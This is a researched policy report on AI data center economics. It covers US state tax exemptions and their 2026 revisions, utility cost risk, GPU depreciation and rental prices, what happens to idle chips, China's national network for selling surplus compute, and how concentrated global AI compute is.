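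Even 30% probably overstates what one state's exemption adds to the country's total capacity, because some of the projects would have gone to other states. When Ohio halved the sales tax for a $444 million data center in Springfield, a local development official said the tax break was a major factor in choosing Ohio over Minnesota, Texas, California and Wyoming. It may have moved the project without adding to national capacity. By JLARC's count, 34 states exempt data centers and four more have no sales tax. An exemption gives a state little advantage when nearly every competitor offers one, but a state that withdraws its exemption alone may lose projects.

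The size of the exemption also limits how much surplus it can create. JLARC estimates that the owner of a typical data center, which costs $250 million to $325 million to build and equip, saves $9 million to $15.5 million at the start, or roughly 4%. In the earlier example of ten cities, a builder broke even with 50% of a site in use, and a subsidy of 40% lowered this to 30%. A subsidy of 4% would lower it only to 48%, so a company that expected to fill only a third of its site would still lose money.

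Local property tax relief adds a little. For a typical three-building complex near Atlanta worth more than $2 billion, Georgia's evaluation estimates that local governments would forgo $5.9 million of a $33.6 million annual tax bill. Ten years of this relief would be worth about 3% of the complex's value and would lower break-even use to between 46% and 47%. Such sums can decide which of two similar places wins a project, as in Slattery's auctions, but they are too small to make many unprofitable projects profitable.

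The split between state and local finances encourages bidding for data centers. In Virginia, the state bears most of the lost sales tax, while counties can collect property tax on the buildings and the computers. Data centers provide up to 31% of local revenue in the five counties with established markets, and they need few schools or roads because they employ few people. Some counties have cut their tax rates on computer equipment to attract more data centers. New Albany, Ohio, which has 68 data center buildings finished or under construction, collected $10 million from a special charge on them in one year and spent some of it on a police station and a park. Data centers may therefore benefit local finances even when the state as a whole loses money.

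### Do they favour small sites or large ones?

American tax exemptions mostly favor large sites, which should limit fragmentation. Since August 2025, Florida has exempted only data centers with at least 100 megawatts of computing equipment, enough for about 80,000 H100 chips. Alabama offers 10 years of relief to projects of up to $200 million and as many as 30 years to those above $400 million. Virginia will extend its exemption to 2050 for a company that invests at least $100 billion and creates 2,500 jobs.

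Lower investment thresholds in rural areas let smaller data centers qualify for subsidies. Georgia requires an investment of $250 million in its more populous counties, but only $25 million and five jobs in counties with fewer than 30,000 people. At the mid-2025 price of about $500,000 for sixteen H100s, $25 million would buy about 800 chips if none of it were spent on a building. A data center of that size could run AI models but could not train a leading one.

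Discounts like this have had little effect so far. JLARC found that very few data centers had qualified under Virginia's lower minimums for distressed areas, many of which lack high-voltage power lines or large flat sites. Most of Georgia's data centers are still around Atlanta. An American county has to persuade a company to build there and put up nearly all the money, whereas a Chinese county could pay for a computing center itself.

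### Idle chips, unpowered buildings and unbuilt projects

People who warn of an American data center glut may mean chips with no workloads to run, finished buildings without power, or announced projects that nobody will build.

The property firm CBRE found that 1.6% of capacity in rental data centers in the main American markets was vacant in the first half of 2025, and that tenants had already signed for about three-quarters of the space under construction. In Atlanta alone, tenants took up just over 700 megawatts of additional space during 2024. The American market has grown quickly since then, but it started from much higher occupancy than the western Chinese hall with less than a fifth of its racks filled.

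Vacancy rates measure how much of landlords' data center space is unleased, so a leased hall counts as occupied even if the tenant's chips are idle. The rates also exclude the data centers that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft build for themselves. Some American chips certainly sit idle part of the time, as on the university cluster that Sheinberg and colleagues studied, but users there were queuing, so the chips were not idle for lack of customers.

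Some finished data centers stand empty because they lack electricity. In late 2025, two new ones in Santa Clara, California, with nearly 100 megawatts of planned capacity between them, had no tenants because the city's utility could not yet supply them. A sales tax exemption can't be the cause, because California doesn't offer one for data centers. Around the same time, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company was shorter of powered buildings than of chips, and that chips could end up in storage because it had nowhere to plug them in. Those chips would be idle because demand for data centers had grown faster than the supply of electricity. A Chinese center with power but no customers is idle for lack of demand, though both cases would lower a national utilisation rate.

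Unbuilt projects are by far the largest group. In December 2025, Georgia had 63 active data centers, 35 under construction and 249 announced. If developers completed them all, the state would have more than five times as many active data centers. In Pennsylvania, one legislator counted 16 proposals in Lackawanna County and described a speculative "gold rush", according to the Williamsport Sun-Gazette's *State House votes to revoke tax break for data center industry* (2026).

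Developers can announce a project at little expense, and several may be competing for the same tenant. A developer may also request power from several utilities and build only where it can connect first. A total of announced projects therefore counts some data centers more than once and includes others that will never be built. An unbuilt data center leaves no chips idle, but it can cost the public a lot of money if a utility invests in supplying it with power.

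### Power plants for customers who may not come

Utilities have to decide years ahead whether to believe announcements of new data centers. An independent forecast for JLARC projected that Virginia's electricity demand would double within ten years, mainly because of data centers, if nothing limited their growth. Meeting even half of that growth would take a new 1,500-megawatt gas plant about every two years for fifteen years, setting aside the state's clean energy law. Georgia's main utility has said it may need up to 10,000 megawatts of new generating capacity, about 80% of it for data centers.

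JLARC warns that if the data centers never arrive, or several close, utilities would have to recover the cost of their plants and lines from existing customers. For example, if a utility spent $200 million a year on plants it had built for a campus that never opened, and found no other buyer for the power, it would need an extra $200 a year from each of its million other customers.

Electric cooperatives, which are non-profit utilities owned by their customers, are at greater risk because a data center's bill can be large compared with their other sales. If a data center failed to pay, the other members would have to cover the debt, and JLARC thinks a large enough unpaid bill could bankrupt a cooperative. It expects about 60% of Virginia's data center growth to be in areas that cooperatives serve.

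One remedy is to make developers commit money before anyone builds. In 2025 the utility AEP Ohio won permission to charge new data centers for at least 85% of the power they request, even if they use less. Requests in its area then fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13. Some of the dropped projects may have moved to other utilities, but the decline suggests that developers had little confidence in many of them. Beijing's rule that new projects need a signed agreement from a buyer of compute serves a similar purpose.

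Tax breaks for data centers also become harder to end once utilities have expanded the grid to serve them. JLARC notes that if the industry shrank after Virginia's exemption expired, fewer customers would share the cost of the existing grid, so households would pay more. A state may therefore keep subsidising data centers partly so that utilities can recover what they have already spent on them.

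### What the states did in 2026

*Backlash Spurs Review of Data Center Tax Breaks* (Moore, 2026) reports that more than a dozen states were curtailing or rewriting their data center tax exemptions by March 2026. Lawmakers objected to the lost revenue, the demand for electricity and water, and the small number of permanent jobs, but few complained that the data centers were empty.

Pennsylvania did not repeal its tax exemption, although news reports can give that impression. In late June the state House voted 197 to 5 for House Bill 2198, which would have ended the exemption. The Senate put the same language into a different tax bill (News From The States, 2026) and passed that bill the same month. A bill must pass both chambers with the same text to become law, and neither bill did.

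Pennsylvania's July budget left the exemption unchanged, according to PA Chamber's *2026-27 State Budget Recap* (2026). Huangpu (2026) reported that the exemption should cost the state $2 billion by mid-2031. House Democrats and Senate Republicans blamed each other for failing to reach a deal (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Despite votes for repeal in both chambers, the exemption was still in place as the session was ending in October. The only new data center rule to have reached the governor by then required sites using more than 10 megawatts to disclose their energy and water use, according to Caruso, Huangpu and White (2026), in *Bipartisan bills set to fail as PA legislature wraps its session*.

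In Virginia, the state Senate proposed ending the exemption in 2027, which The Commonwealth Institute, a Virginia policy group, says would have raised more than $1.9 billion in two years. Andrews (2026) reported in *Virginia budget with data center tax moves to Spanberger's desk* that the compromise budget legislators passed in June kept the exemption and added a tax on electricity use, which should bring in $600 million a year for two years. Senators promised to keep seeking repeal. The compromise leaves server purchases untaxed but taxes running the servers, which is an odd policy if the state wants them used. The effect on use is probably small, because electricity is a minor part of the hourly cost of an AI chip.

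Washington State went further with a law, signed in April, that ended the exemption for replacement servers at existing data centers in July, according to Uptime Institute's *UII UPDATE 487* (2026). Governor Bob Ferguson later proposed ending the last exemption for new data centers, a change that needs the legislature's approval.

Ohio's legislature voted in 2025 to end the exemption for future data centers, but Governor Mike DeWine vetoed the measure, saying the state had to compete for investment. By July 2026 he had imposed a moratorium on exemptions. In Georgia, Governor Brian Kemp vetoed a suspension of the state's exemption in 2024 as too abrupt, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *DATA SURGE* (2026), which puts the exemption's expected cost at more than $700 million a year from 2027. Several bills to limit the exemption followed in 2026, but none became law, according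 to Compute Law Blog, a small legal site.

Texas lawmakers next meet in January 2027. Joan Huffman, who chairs the state Senate's finance committee, called the latest costs "unsustainable" and is considering a bill to repeal or limit the exemption. Michigan legislators have proposed repealing a tax break less than two years old. In Wisconsin, both major candidates for governor in 2026 supported ending the state's exemption, according to The Madison Focal's *Wisconsin data center tax break entered law through 2023 budget amendment* (2026).

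These changes could help show what the exemptions achieved. If companies in Washington keep replacing their servers on the usual schedule after July 2026, the state was probably paying for purchases that would have happened anyway. If they keep old chips longer, the exemption was influencing equipment purchases as well as location. Researchers could learn even more by comparing how many new projects have tenants before and after a repeal.

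### India, Europe and Japan

India's national AI programme mostly subsidises the use of computing power. It pays up to 40% of the bill when start-ups, researchers and public bodies rent chips from approved private suppliers, who had offered about 38,000 GPUs by late 2025. A supplier without customers receives none of this money, so the programme gives little protection to companies that build in the wrong place. Separately, Indian states such as Maharashtra and Tamil Nadu compete to attract data centers by offering cheaper land and electricity.

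In 2024 Japan's government promised five cloud companies up to 72.5 billion yen towards equipment. Up to 50.1 billion of that was for Sakura Internet, covering about half of its planned investment in GPUs. In the ten-city example, a 50% subsidy would reduce break-even use from 50% to 25%, while a typical American tax exemption would reduce it only to 48%. Japan's subsidy could therefore keep a mostly idle cluster profitable, though the company must still fund the other half itself and would lose that money if nobody used the cluster.

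The European Union uses public money to build compute as a public service. By October 2025 it had chosen 19 "AI factories", which give researchers and small firms time on public supercomputers and help using them. National governments share the cost, and many want a site of their own, so the programme is designed to spread machines across many countries. A public supercomputer can stay open without covering its costs from fees, so low use is easier to tolerate. It can also be full of users who would never have paid the market price, so high utilisation would not prove that Europe had built the right amount.

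The EU's planned "gigafactories" would be far larger, with about 100,000 advanced chips each. By June 2025, the European Commission had received 76 proposals for 60 sites in 16 countries, but it planned only about five gigafactories. The Commission can prevent the duplication that would result if every country built its own, because it chooses among the bidders before construction. It will face pressure to satisfy more of them by splitting the money.

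### Who loses if the customers don't come?

American tax exemptions leave the builder with nearly all of the risk. A company that buys $1 billion of servers in Texas and finds no use for them saves $62.5 million in tax but may lose most of the purchase price. In many Chinese cities, a state-owned company buys the servers, so the public bears the loss if they sit idle, while the officials who approved the project can still report a large investment.

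Most of the benefit from American subsidies also goes to companies that need the capacity themselves. Five companies received 82% of Virginia's tax savings in 2023, according to The Commonwealth Institute, and Henrico Citizen names Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft as the main beneficiaries. In Washington, ProPublica found that Microsoft had received more than 65% of the savings since 2018. If outside customers rent less than expected, these companies can use the chips for their own models and products, while a state-owned landlord in a Chinese county has no such use for them.

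The same contrast exists inside China between local governments' data centres and those of companies such as Alibaba and Tencent, which build for their own services as well as for customers. In-house demand therefore seems to protect against idle capacity in both countries, though these large companies also have better engineers and chips than a typical local centre.

The American subsidy system has not yet been through a fall in demand for AI. Fibre companies in the 1990s built far more than customers needed, even though they bore their own losses. Some newer AI cloud companies rent most of their chips to a few large customers, so one cancelled contract could leave thousands of chips idle. If that happened widely, states would lose little more revenue, because companies that stop buying servers stop using the tax exemption. Households, however, could keep paying for the new power plants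 for decades.

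## What happens to AI chips that nobody uses?

An AI chip loses value whether or not anyone uses it, so an owner without customers has little time to decide what to do. The owner can keep the chip running at a loss, rent it out cheaply, sell it, scrap it, or hand the business over to a stronger company. China's government is adding another option, a national network that would sell spare capacity from many data centres at once. Most of these choices became less costly for owners in 2026, when rents for fairly old chips rose, although most analysts had expected them to keep falling.

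### How quickly chips lose value

Newer chips do more work with the same electricity. *AI Chip Lifespans*, from CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton University, explains how this can destroy the value of a chip that still works. Many data centers cannot get more power, so an old chip uses electricity that a newer one could put to better use. If the new chip does three times as much work per kilowatt, an owner who keeps the old one gives up two-thirds of the possible output. The old chip is worth almost nothing once its power and cooling cost more than its output sells for.

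Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *DumpsterCluster*, collected second-hand prices for two older Nvidia chips. The V100 cost $10,000 at its launch in May 2018 and about $60 in bulk by March 2026. One version of the A100 went from $12,000 in May 2020 to $1,900. The decline follows a curve,

price = launch price × e^(−(t/τ)^β),

where t is the chip's age in months, τ sets the timescale, and a β above 1 means that the decline speeds up with age. For the V100, τ is 48.3 and β is 2.43. On that curve the chip keeps 61% of its price after three years, 37% after four and 18% after five. The curve is only rough. Cao and colleagues had no resale prices for the first three or four years, and the formula gives about $700 for a six-year-old V100, when they had paid $215 themselves.

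Accountants spread a chip's price over the years they expect it to be useful. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) gives the resulting cost per hour of use as P / (Y × 8,760 × u), where P is the price, Y the life in years, 8,760 the hours in a year and u the share of hours in use. For an H100 at $32,000, roughly its list price in 2024, the formula gives these hourly costs:

| Share of hours in use | Three-year life | Six-year life |
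|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1.22 | $0.61 |
| 70% | $1.74 | $0.87 |
| 30% | $4.06 | $2.03 |

Halving a chip's life raises its hourly cost as much as halving its use, so owners care a great deal about estimating that life correctly. CoreWeave, the largest of the newer AI cloud companies, assumes six years. Its competitor Nebius switched from four years to five in January 2026. Fortune (2025) reported that Michael Burry, an investor who foresaw the American housing crash of 2008, called stretching these estimates "one of the most common frauds in the modern era". SiliconANGLE (2025) defends the six-year estimate by arguing that each chip can spend two years on training, two on answering users live, and two on batch work that can wait.

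### The rent recovery of 2026

By December 2025 an H100 rented for about $2.10 an hour, down from more than $8 at its peak. CITP concluded that owners were charging little more than their running costs. But rents had just passed their lowest point. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that one-year contracts rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, when customers could hardly find an H100 at any price. Some owners renewed old contracts at the rates agreed two or three years earlier.

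*H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that in October 2026 an index of actual H100 rental deals stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53. A month later Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, told analysts that some customers were renewing leases on H100-generation chips at up to twice the original price (王 and 谭, 2026, *直击英伟达财报电话会，Token降价、旧芯片涨租*). Nvidia sells chips and SemiAnalysis helps arrange rentals, so both benefit if people believe old chips hold their value, but independent trackers also show prices for chips of that age moving in the same direction.

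Rental prices for even older chips did not recover. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) tracks advertised prices at 75 providers. Between October 2024 and November 2026, the median for chips released from 2020 to 2023 rose from $1.35 to $1.60 an hour, while the median for chips released before 2020 fell from $1.77 to $1.06.

An H100 rented out around the clock at $2.35 an hour could earn $20,600 in the year from March 2026. Leaving it switched off instead would save roughly 15,000 kilowatt-hours, including cooling, worth about $1,200 at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. The owner would be $19,400 worse off, which is more than the $18,500 price of a second-hand H100 in March 2026. If customers would have rented the chip for only 60% of the hours, the loss would still be about $11,600. These figures exclude the chip's fall in resale value, because it would have aged anyway.

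### Running at a loss, or renting cheaply

Chinese owners faced these choices in early 2025, before the recovery. TechSpot, citing MIT Technology Review, reported that the monthly rent for a server with eight H100s had dropped from around 180,000 yuan to 75,000 (about $10,300). It also reported that some operators preferred leaving their centres idle to running them at a loss.

Electricity costs too little to explain that decision. Before cooling, eight H100s use about 3,100 yuan of power a month at eastern Chinese prices, which is 4% of the reduced rent. Staff, network lines and the building cost far more when few customers share them. The western centre cost 30 million yuan a year to run. With under 15% of its thousand planned chips in use, it would have sold about 1.3 million card-hours a year, which would have brought in only 17 million yuan even at H100 rents. Closing a centre saves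 money if most of its costs then stop, but the debt remains either way.

Cutting the price further does not always help. A new centre in Zhengzhou gave local technology firms free compute vouchers and still struggled to find users.

Old chips can still run inference, as Cao and colleagues showed by building a cluster from 128 used V100s and running it for a year. Each chip has too little memory for a large model, so they gave each one only about one layer. Each chip passes its result to the next in a chain of up to 80, while the computers' CPUs move data in the background. The links between old chips are slow, but this arrangement sends little data over them. Cao and colleagues also tested the chips for faults before using them and kept 10% spare.

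The whole cluster would have cost $22,000 to build in March 2026, compared with $600,000 for a new machine with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips. For a small model of 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), the cluster produced about twelve times as much text per dollar of equipment. For a model of 70 billion parameters, its advantage almost disappears once the price includes everything besides the GPUs, at roughly 0.07 tokens a second per dollar against 0.06 for the B200 machine. The old chips also use far more energy. On an average electricity grid, their total carbon emissions per token are about four times as high for the small model and over forty times as high for the large one. Retired chips therefore suit small models in places with very cheap power. Western China has cheap power, but most of its surplus chips are much newer than these.

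### Selling the chips

Xiao Li, a former property contractor who moved into AI infrastructure in 2023, described the Chinese resale market of early 2025: "Everyone seems to be selling, but there aren't many buyers". Two data center projects Li knew of could not attract more investment, and their managers were trying to get rid of surplus GPUs. At the peak, black-market traders had sold H100s smuggled into Shenzhen despite American export controls for up to 200,000 yuan ($28,000) each.

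CITP later explained why sellers anywhere could face this kind of trouble. A used H100 is useful only to somebody with power, cooling and technicians, and most such buyers already own chips. If demand falls, they will be trying to sell their own chips at the same time.

Owners who kept their chips did much better, because demand rose. Smugglers' prices in China for restricted Nvidia chips more than doubled between January and June 2026, according to a Financial Times report cited in IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026*. A machine with H200 chips, which are slightly newer than the H100, cost 2.45 million yuan in February 2025, and its market value over a year later was 3 million yuan, according to TrendForce's *NVIDIA H100 Rentals in China Reportedly Up 20%–30% as Token Demand Surges*.

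The recovery was less help to data centres full of chips that customers avoid. Even so, Alibaba raised cloud prices by 5% to 34% in April 2026 on products that included its own Zhenwu chip. Customers will apparently pay more for a Chinese chip from an operator they trust, which suggests that some idle chips would be worth more if a different operator ran them.

### Takeovers and scrapping

AI cloud companies are still at risk of default despite rising rents. Reuters' *CoreWeave shares, bonds slide further as AI debt fears mount* (2026) reports that CoreWeave had about $50 billion of debt in October 2026 and expected revenue of nearly $13 billion for the year. The cost of insuring its debt implied a 63% chance of default within five years, up from about 30% a year earlier.

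Feeley (2026), in *Are the Neoclouds Done?*, argues that such companies will fail when they have to refinance, even if customers still want their chips. In an invented example, a company borrows $700 million against a $1 billion cluster. If the cluster's resale value drops by 57%, as H100 rents did between late 2023 and October 2025, the lender holds $430 million of security for a $700 million loan. Contract rents reached their low in October 2025, so the example exaggerates the danger for a lender in late 2026. But it shows that even a brief fall in prices could cause a default.

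クラウド Watch's *需要は強いのに売られるネオクラウド 80％超が独立維持は困難との予測も* (2026) also points to consolidation, reporting a forecast that more than 80% of neoclouds will find it hard to stay independent. As of late November 2026, however, the specialists interviewed in Kulp's *What happens if your neocloud fails?* (2026) still saw a failure as something to prepare for. They expected a failed company's chips to be resold at a new price and stay in use, with little disruption for customers.

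A buyer may want the site more than the chips. The median American power project completed in 2025 started operating 61 months after requesting a grid connection, so buying a building that already has power saves years. Feeley expects large technology companies and state investors to buy such sites for a fraction of what they cost, much as a Singaporean company bought Global Crossing's cables. The new owner might then sell the old chips and replace them, so a takeover can delay their resale without preventing it.

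Nvidia has a financial interest in avoiding such failures. According to Kress, it checks that a customer's building can take the equipment and that the money is in place before shipping. For some customers with weaker credit ratings, it also asks whether anyone has agreed to buy the compute.

Scrapping is the least documented outcome for unused chips. According to Compute Law Blog, American owners who retire chips must follow electronic waste rules, and export rules if they sell abroad. They also need to wipe any customer data; the bank Morgan Stanley paid $155 million in fines and settlements after failing to do so with old equipment. Removing, wiping and testing a V100 could easily cost more than the $60 a buyer would pay for it. The same work on an H100 would cost far less than the chip's $18,500 price.

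### China's network for selling surplus compute

In May 2025, China's industry ministry, MIIT, published a plan, *算力互联互通行动计划*, to link the country's "public" compute, which apparently means capacity that owners offer to outside customers. The ministry aimed to have common standards, identification codes and trading platforms in place and the leading computing companies connected by the end of 2026, and to connect nearly all public compute by 2028. China News Service reported that CAICT, the ministry's research institute, began building a trial network with the three state telecoms companies on 17 May 2025.

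The network has one national node, a set of regional nodes, and others for particular industries. *国家算力互联互通节点建设方案*, the official design, gives each regional and industry node six systems that together work like an online marketplace. A computing centre joins in these steps:

1. Its owner registers at the node's service centre.
2. The node assigns the capacity a unique code, which it obtains through the national node.
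3. Engineers adapt the centre's software so that the node can reach its chips.
4. The capacity goes on sale, and the national node can see it too.

Shanghai began recruiting its first compute suppliers in 2026, with a deadline of 15 June. The city's data bureau required them to report the type and amount of compute they had, connect it to the city's platforms, provide stable service, and normally commit for at least a year. The national design also includes a monitoring system that collects live information about the hardware, platforms, applications and movement of jobs. If it works as planned, officials will see how many chips there are and some of what they are doing.

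A customer states what the job needs. The selection system searches the registered centres, recommends some of them and can choose a network route. The service centre then sells the computing power, schedules the job and delivers the data. Chen Yili, CAICT's deputy chief engineer, told a conference in 2025 that customers would not need to care which chips ran their jobs, according to w.media's *China to build national cloud service to sell excess computing power* (2025). Fang Lei, whose company Jiuzhang sells compute, told China Securities Journal that customers should combine computing power themselves, because they care most about the bill.

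By mid-2026 the national node was running, and officials were still organising the others. Telecoms companies, local governments and supercomputing centres had complicated the plan by starting rival networks, which were also meant to reduce fragmentation. CAICT's *算力互联网体系架构研究报告* (2026) describes these networks as divided by industry and region, and reports that customers still had trouble finding compute, moving jobs to it and using it well.

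The network can also encourage more building. Chongqing's municipal government wants to have 100,000 petaflops (100 exaflops) of AI compute that it can assign to jobs by 2027, and plans to draw some of it from Xinjiang. But its plan supports building new clusters of ten thousand chips, some of them at a joint base in Xinjiang, as well as using existing capacity. Officials can meet a target for network capacity, like a target for racks, without selling any computing time.

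### Why the surplus may be hard to sell

Long-distance connections are becoming less of an obstacle. The annual rent of a fast dedicated line, which could once exceed 1 million yuan, has fallen to between 200,000 and 300,000 yuan. Network delay matters little for most AI services, but the data for a large job has to be moved to the centre that runs it. Moving 100 terabytes over a line that carries 10 gigabits a second takes about 22 hours, which is acceptable for a month of training but impractical for a job that lasts an hour. Tencent's Tang Daosheng cited distance from the data as one reason why matching jobs to centres is so complex, and proposed that companies instead make better use of the compute they already have.

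The mixture of chips is a harder problem. Tom's Hardware's *China is developing nation-spanning network to sell surplus data center compute power* casts doubt on whether anyone can merge centres that run Nvidia's CUDA software with those that use CANN, Huawei's equivalent, into one seamless cloud. It suggests MIIT might have to let customers choose their chips, which would fill the Nvidia centres and leave the Huawei ones underused. Chen's promise is more realistic for customers who only want answers from a finished model, because the operator can prepare that model for each kind of chip in advance. Customers who bring their own code still have to rewrite it for a different kind of chip.

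Uneven quality may limit sales even among centres with the same chips. Two centres could each register a thousand chips, one well tuned and one not, and a customer could not tell them apart from a code that records only type and quantity. The network could publish test results or past reliability. Poor centres would then remain unused, but the reason would be public.

The network should help most where a centre has good chips but no customers nearby. It can do little for chips that nobody wants, and Zhengzhou's free vouchers suggest that some centres have such chips.

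### Which chips can outsiders still trace?

A chip is easy to trace while it stays in its building, whether or not it runs, but selling it makes it hard to trace. A failed centre with 2,000 H100s could sell them as 250 servers, and each buyer could resell them without telling the first owner. Cao and colleagues built a cluster from 128 working chips they bought for about $200 each, and outsiders know about it because the group published a paper.

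| Fate of the chip | Is the owner known? | Is the location known? |
|---|---|---|
| Left idle or run at a loss | Yes, if it was before | Yes, if it was before |
| Rented out | Yes, though not always the user | Yes |
| Registered with China's network | Yes, to the authorities | Probably, through the regional node |
| Taken over with its site | Yes, usually from company or court filings | Yes, until the buyer replaces it |
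| Sold in small lots | Often only to the last seller | Often not |
| Scrapped | The last owner is | Only if somebody documents the destruction |

Renting can hide who is using a chip, even if the chip never moves. SemiAnalysis has heard of customers who sublet parts of the clusters they rent, so the owner may know only the customer who rented from it directly.

Debt makes chips easier to track. A lender that has taken chips as security for a loan needs to know where they are, and the borrower usually cannot sell them without the lender's consent. A Chinese city that paid cash for its servers has no lender tracking them. The chips on Shenzhen's black market had no reliable record even when new.

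## Is the world's AI computing power becoming more scattered?

By most measures, AI computing power is becoming more concentrated. Five American companies own a growing share of it, the United States receives a growing share of new chips, and the largest data center has been growing faster than total chip sales. China has opened hundreds of small, locally backed data centers in the same period, but together they probably hold less than a tenth of the country's AI compute. The answer depends on whether one measures concentration by chip maker, owner, site or country, because a building boom can spread data centers across more places while the same few companies own most of the chips.

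Researchers add up different chips in H100-equivalents. They divide a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by that of Nvidia's H100, then multiply by the number of chips. Huawei's Ascend 910C counts as about 0.76 and Nvidia's newer B200 as about 2.5. The unit leaves out memory, which matters a great deal for inference (running finished models). According to *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in the newsletter ChinaTalk, the H20, which Nvidia designed for China to comply with American export controls, counts as only 0.15 but is arguably better than an H100 at inference. Chinese buyers acquired about 1.5 million H20s, so the figures below probably understate China's capacity for inference.

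### Chip makers

Five companies (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) design the chips that provide the large majority of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip sales*. Google's share has been growing. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of the chips Broadcom shipped for Google doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. By comparison, the industry's total sales have been growing about 2.5-fold a year, or roughly 25% every three months.

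Huawei is much further behind. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei will produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, the ratio could fall to around one hundredth by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory chips.

Chip design within China is more divided. ChinaTalk has figures for nine Chinese designers besides Huawei, including subsidiaries of Alibaba and Baidu. Together, the nine had sold about 200,000 H100-equivalents, compared with Huawei's 700,000.

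More companies now design AI chips, but production has not spread to more places. Companies still package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, which is how Epoch AI can trace them through customs records (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*).

### Owners

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Even if the five companies were equal in size, their shares alone would give a score of about 1,000 on the concentration index used earlier for shipyards, up from about 800. Chinese shipbuilding, by contrast, became less concentrated during its subsidised boom.

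An earlier study, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz and colleagues, 2025), similarly found that companies' share of the performance of known AI supercomputers had grown rapidly, while the share held by governments and universities had shrunk.

Companies often use chips that they don't own. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts rented chips under the company that owns them. Epoch AI's list of large sites names Anthropic as a user of data centers belonging to Amazon, SpaceX and Fluidstack, a smaller cloud company. A developer's computing power can therefore be spread over several sites and owners even while chip ownership becomes more concentrated.

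The 71% also has a margin of error that Epoch AI does not state. The underlying data leave out smuggled chips. They count a chip as soon as its designer records the sale, which can be months before anyone switches it on, so they include chips waiting in a warehouse for electricity. They also group all Chinese buyers together, so readers cannot tell chips bought by ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, from chips bought by a county government.

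SemiAnalysis provides some of that detail by mapping buildings. Everlyn and colleagues estimate that ByteDance occupies about a fifth of China's delivered data center capacity, nearly all of it rented, while the state telecoms companies own a third. These shares may overlap, since ByteDance could be renting from a telecoms company. Both measure electrical capacity, including capacity for ordinary servers, so ByteDance's share of China's AI chips could be higher or lower. Even so, one tenant occupying a fifth of the country's capacity suggests that the market remains concentrated despite hundreds of local projects.

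### Sites

The largest AI data center's share of the world's compute is probably rising, though it is still small. In August 2024 the largest one that Epoch AI had identified held about 80,000 H100-equivalents. SpaceX's Colossus 2, in Tennessee, was due to hold 1.1 million by July 2026. The largest site's capacity has doubled every seven months, or more than tripled each year, while annual chip sales have grown 2.5-fold. Colossus 2 would account for 5.5% of the 20 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI had counted worldwide when ChinaTalk wrote, and the world total has grown since.

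Large sites have also become more common. No data center in Epoch AI's table had reached 100,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024, but more than two dozen had by mid-2026. The table lists 17 sites for Google alone, some of them unfinished, so Google's computing power is spread across many places but remains under one company's control.

The number of sites in a database is a poor guide to whether AI computing power is becoming more scattered. Epoch AI's database began with 13 American sites. By July 2026 it covered more than 60 sites around the world, with about 27% of deployed AI compute, according to *US dominates world's largest AI data centers as China places three* (Liang, 2026). By mid-September it covered 86 sites and 44%. Most of that increase must have come from finding and measuring more data centers, since two months is too short for so much of the world's compute to move.

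Three of the 60-odd sites were Chinese. One of the largest in China is Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates its computing power at 81,000 H100-equivalents (90% confidence range 36,000 to 141,000), about 7% of Colossus 2's.

Cottier and Bye based the estimate on the cooling units visible in satellite pictures, as Epoch AI did in Omaha. They left out one part of the campus, where buildings of nearly the same shape had so few cooling towers that they probably held no powerful AI chips. Elsewhere, coloured smears around the fans showed that they were running. Cottier and Bye then assumed that Huawei had filled each remaining building with the chips it was selling four months earlier.

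Satellite pictures cannot show how many racks are full, so Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* bases its estimate on a reported rack-fill rate of about 76% for the surrounding development zone. Chinese officials use the same measure to judge whether a data center is empty. If Huawei had filled only 20% of the racks, as in the new hall at a western computing park described earlier, the three operating buildings would hold about 21,000 H100-equivalents.

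Cottier and Bye searched China's main computing hubs and found only two other sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. An Epoch AI table from earlier in 2026 listed Alibaba's Zhangbei site at 130,000, above Horinger's central estimate. Epoch AI may have revised that figure since, but the disagreement shows that even the sizes of China's largest sites are uncertain.

### Countries

China looks much closer to the United States when researchers count data centers than when they count AI chips.

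| What researchers counted | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Data center power capacity, 2026 (SemiAnalysis) | 56 gigawatts | Over 24 gigawatts |
| Performance of known AI clusters, May 2025 (Epoch AI) | About 75% of world total | 15% |
| AI compute acquired since 2022 (Epoch AI) | 72% of world total | About 10% |

The United States leads China by a little over two to one in power capacity and about seven to one in AI compute acquired. The two ratios differ partly because the power figures include ordinary web hosting and storage, and partly because Chinese chips are less powerful. China reportedly has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, so the average AI chip there does roughly half as much as the average chip elsewhere.

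The American share of newly acquired compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026. The Chinese figures in the last column, 15% and then 10%, come from different data, so the fall between them should not be read as a Chinese decline. Epoch AI based the first on individual clusters it knew about and the second on customs records and domestic production. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese cluster figures as lower bounds because so much of the country's computing infrastructure is hidden.

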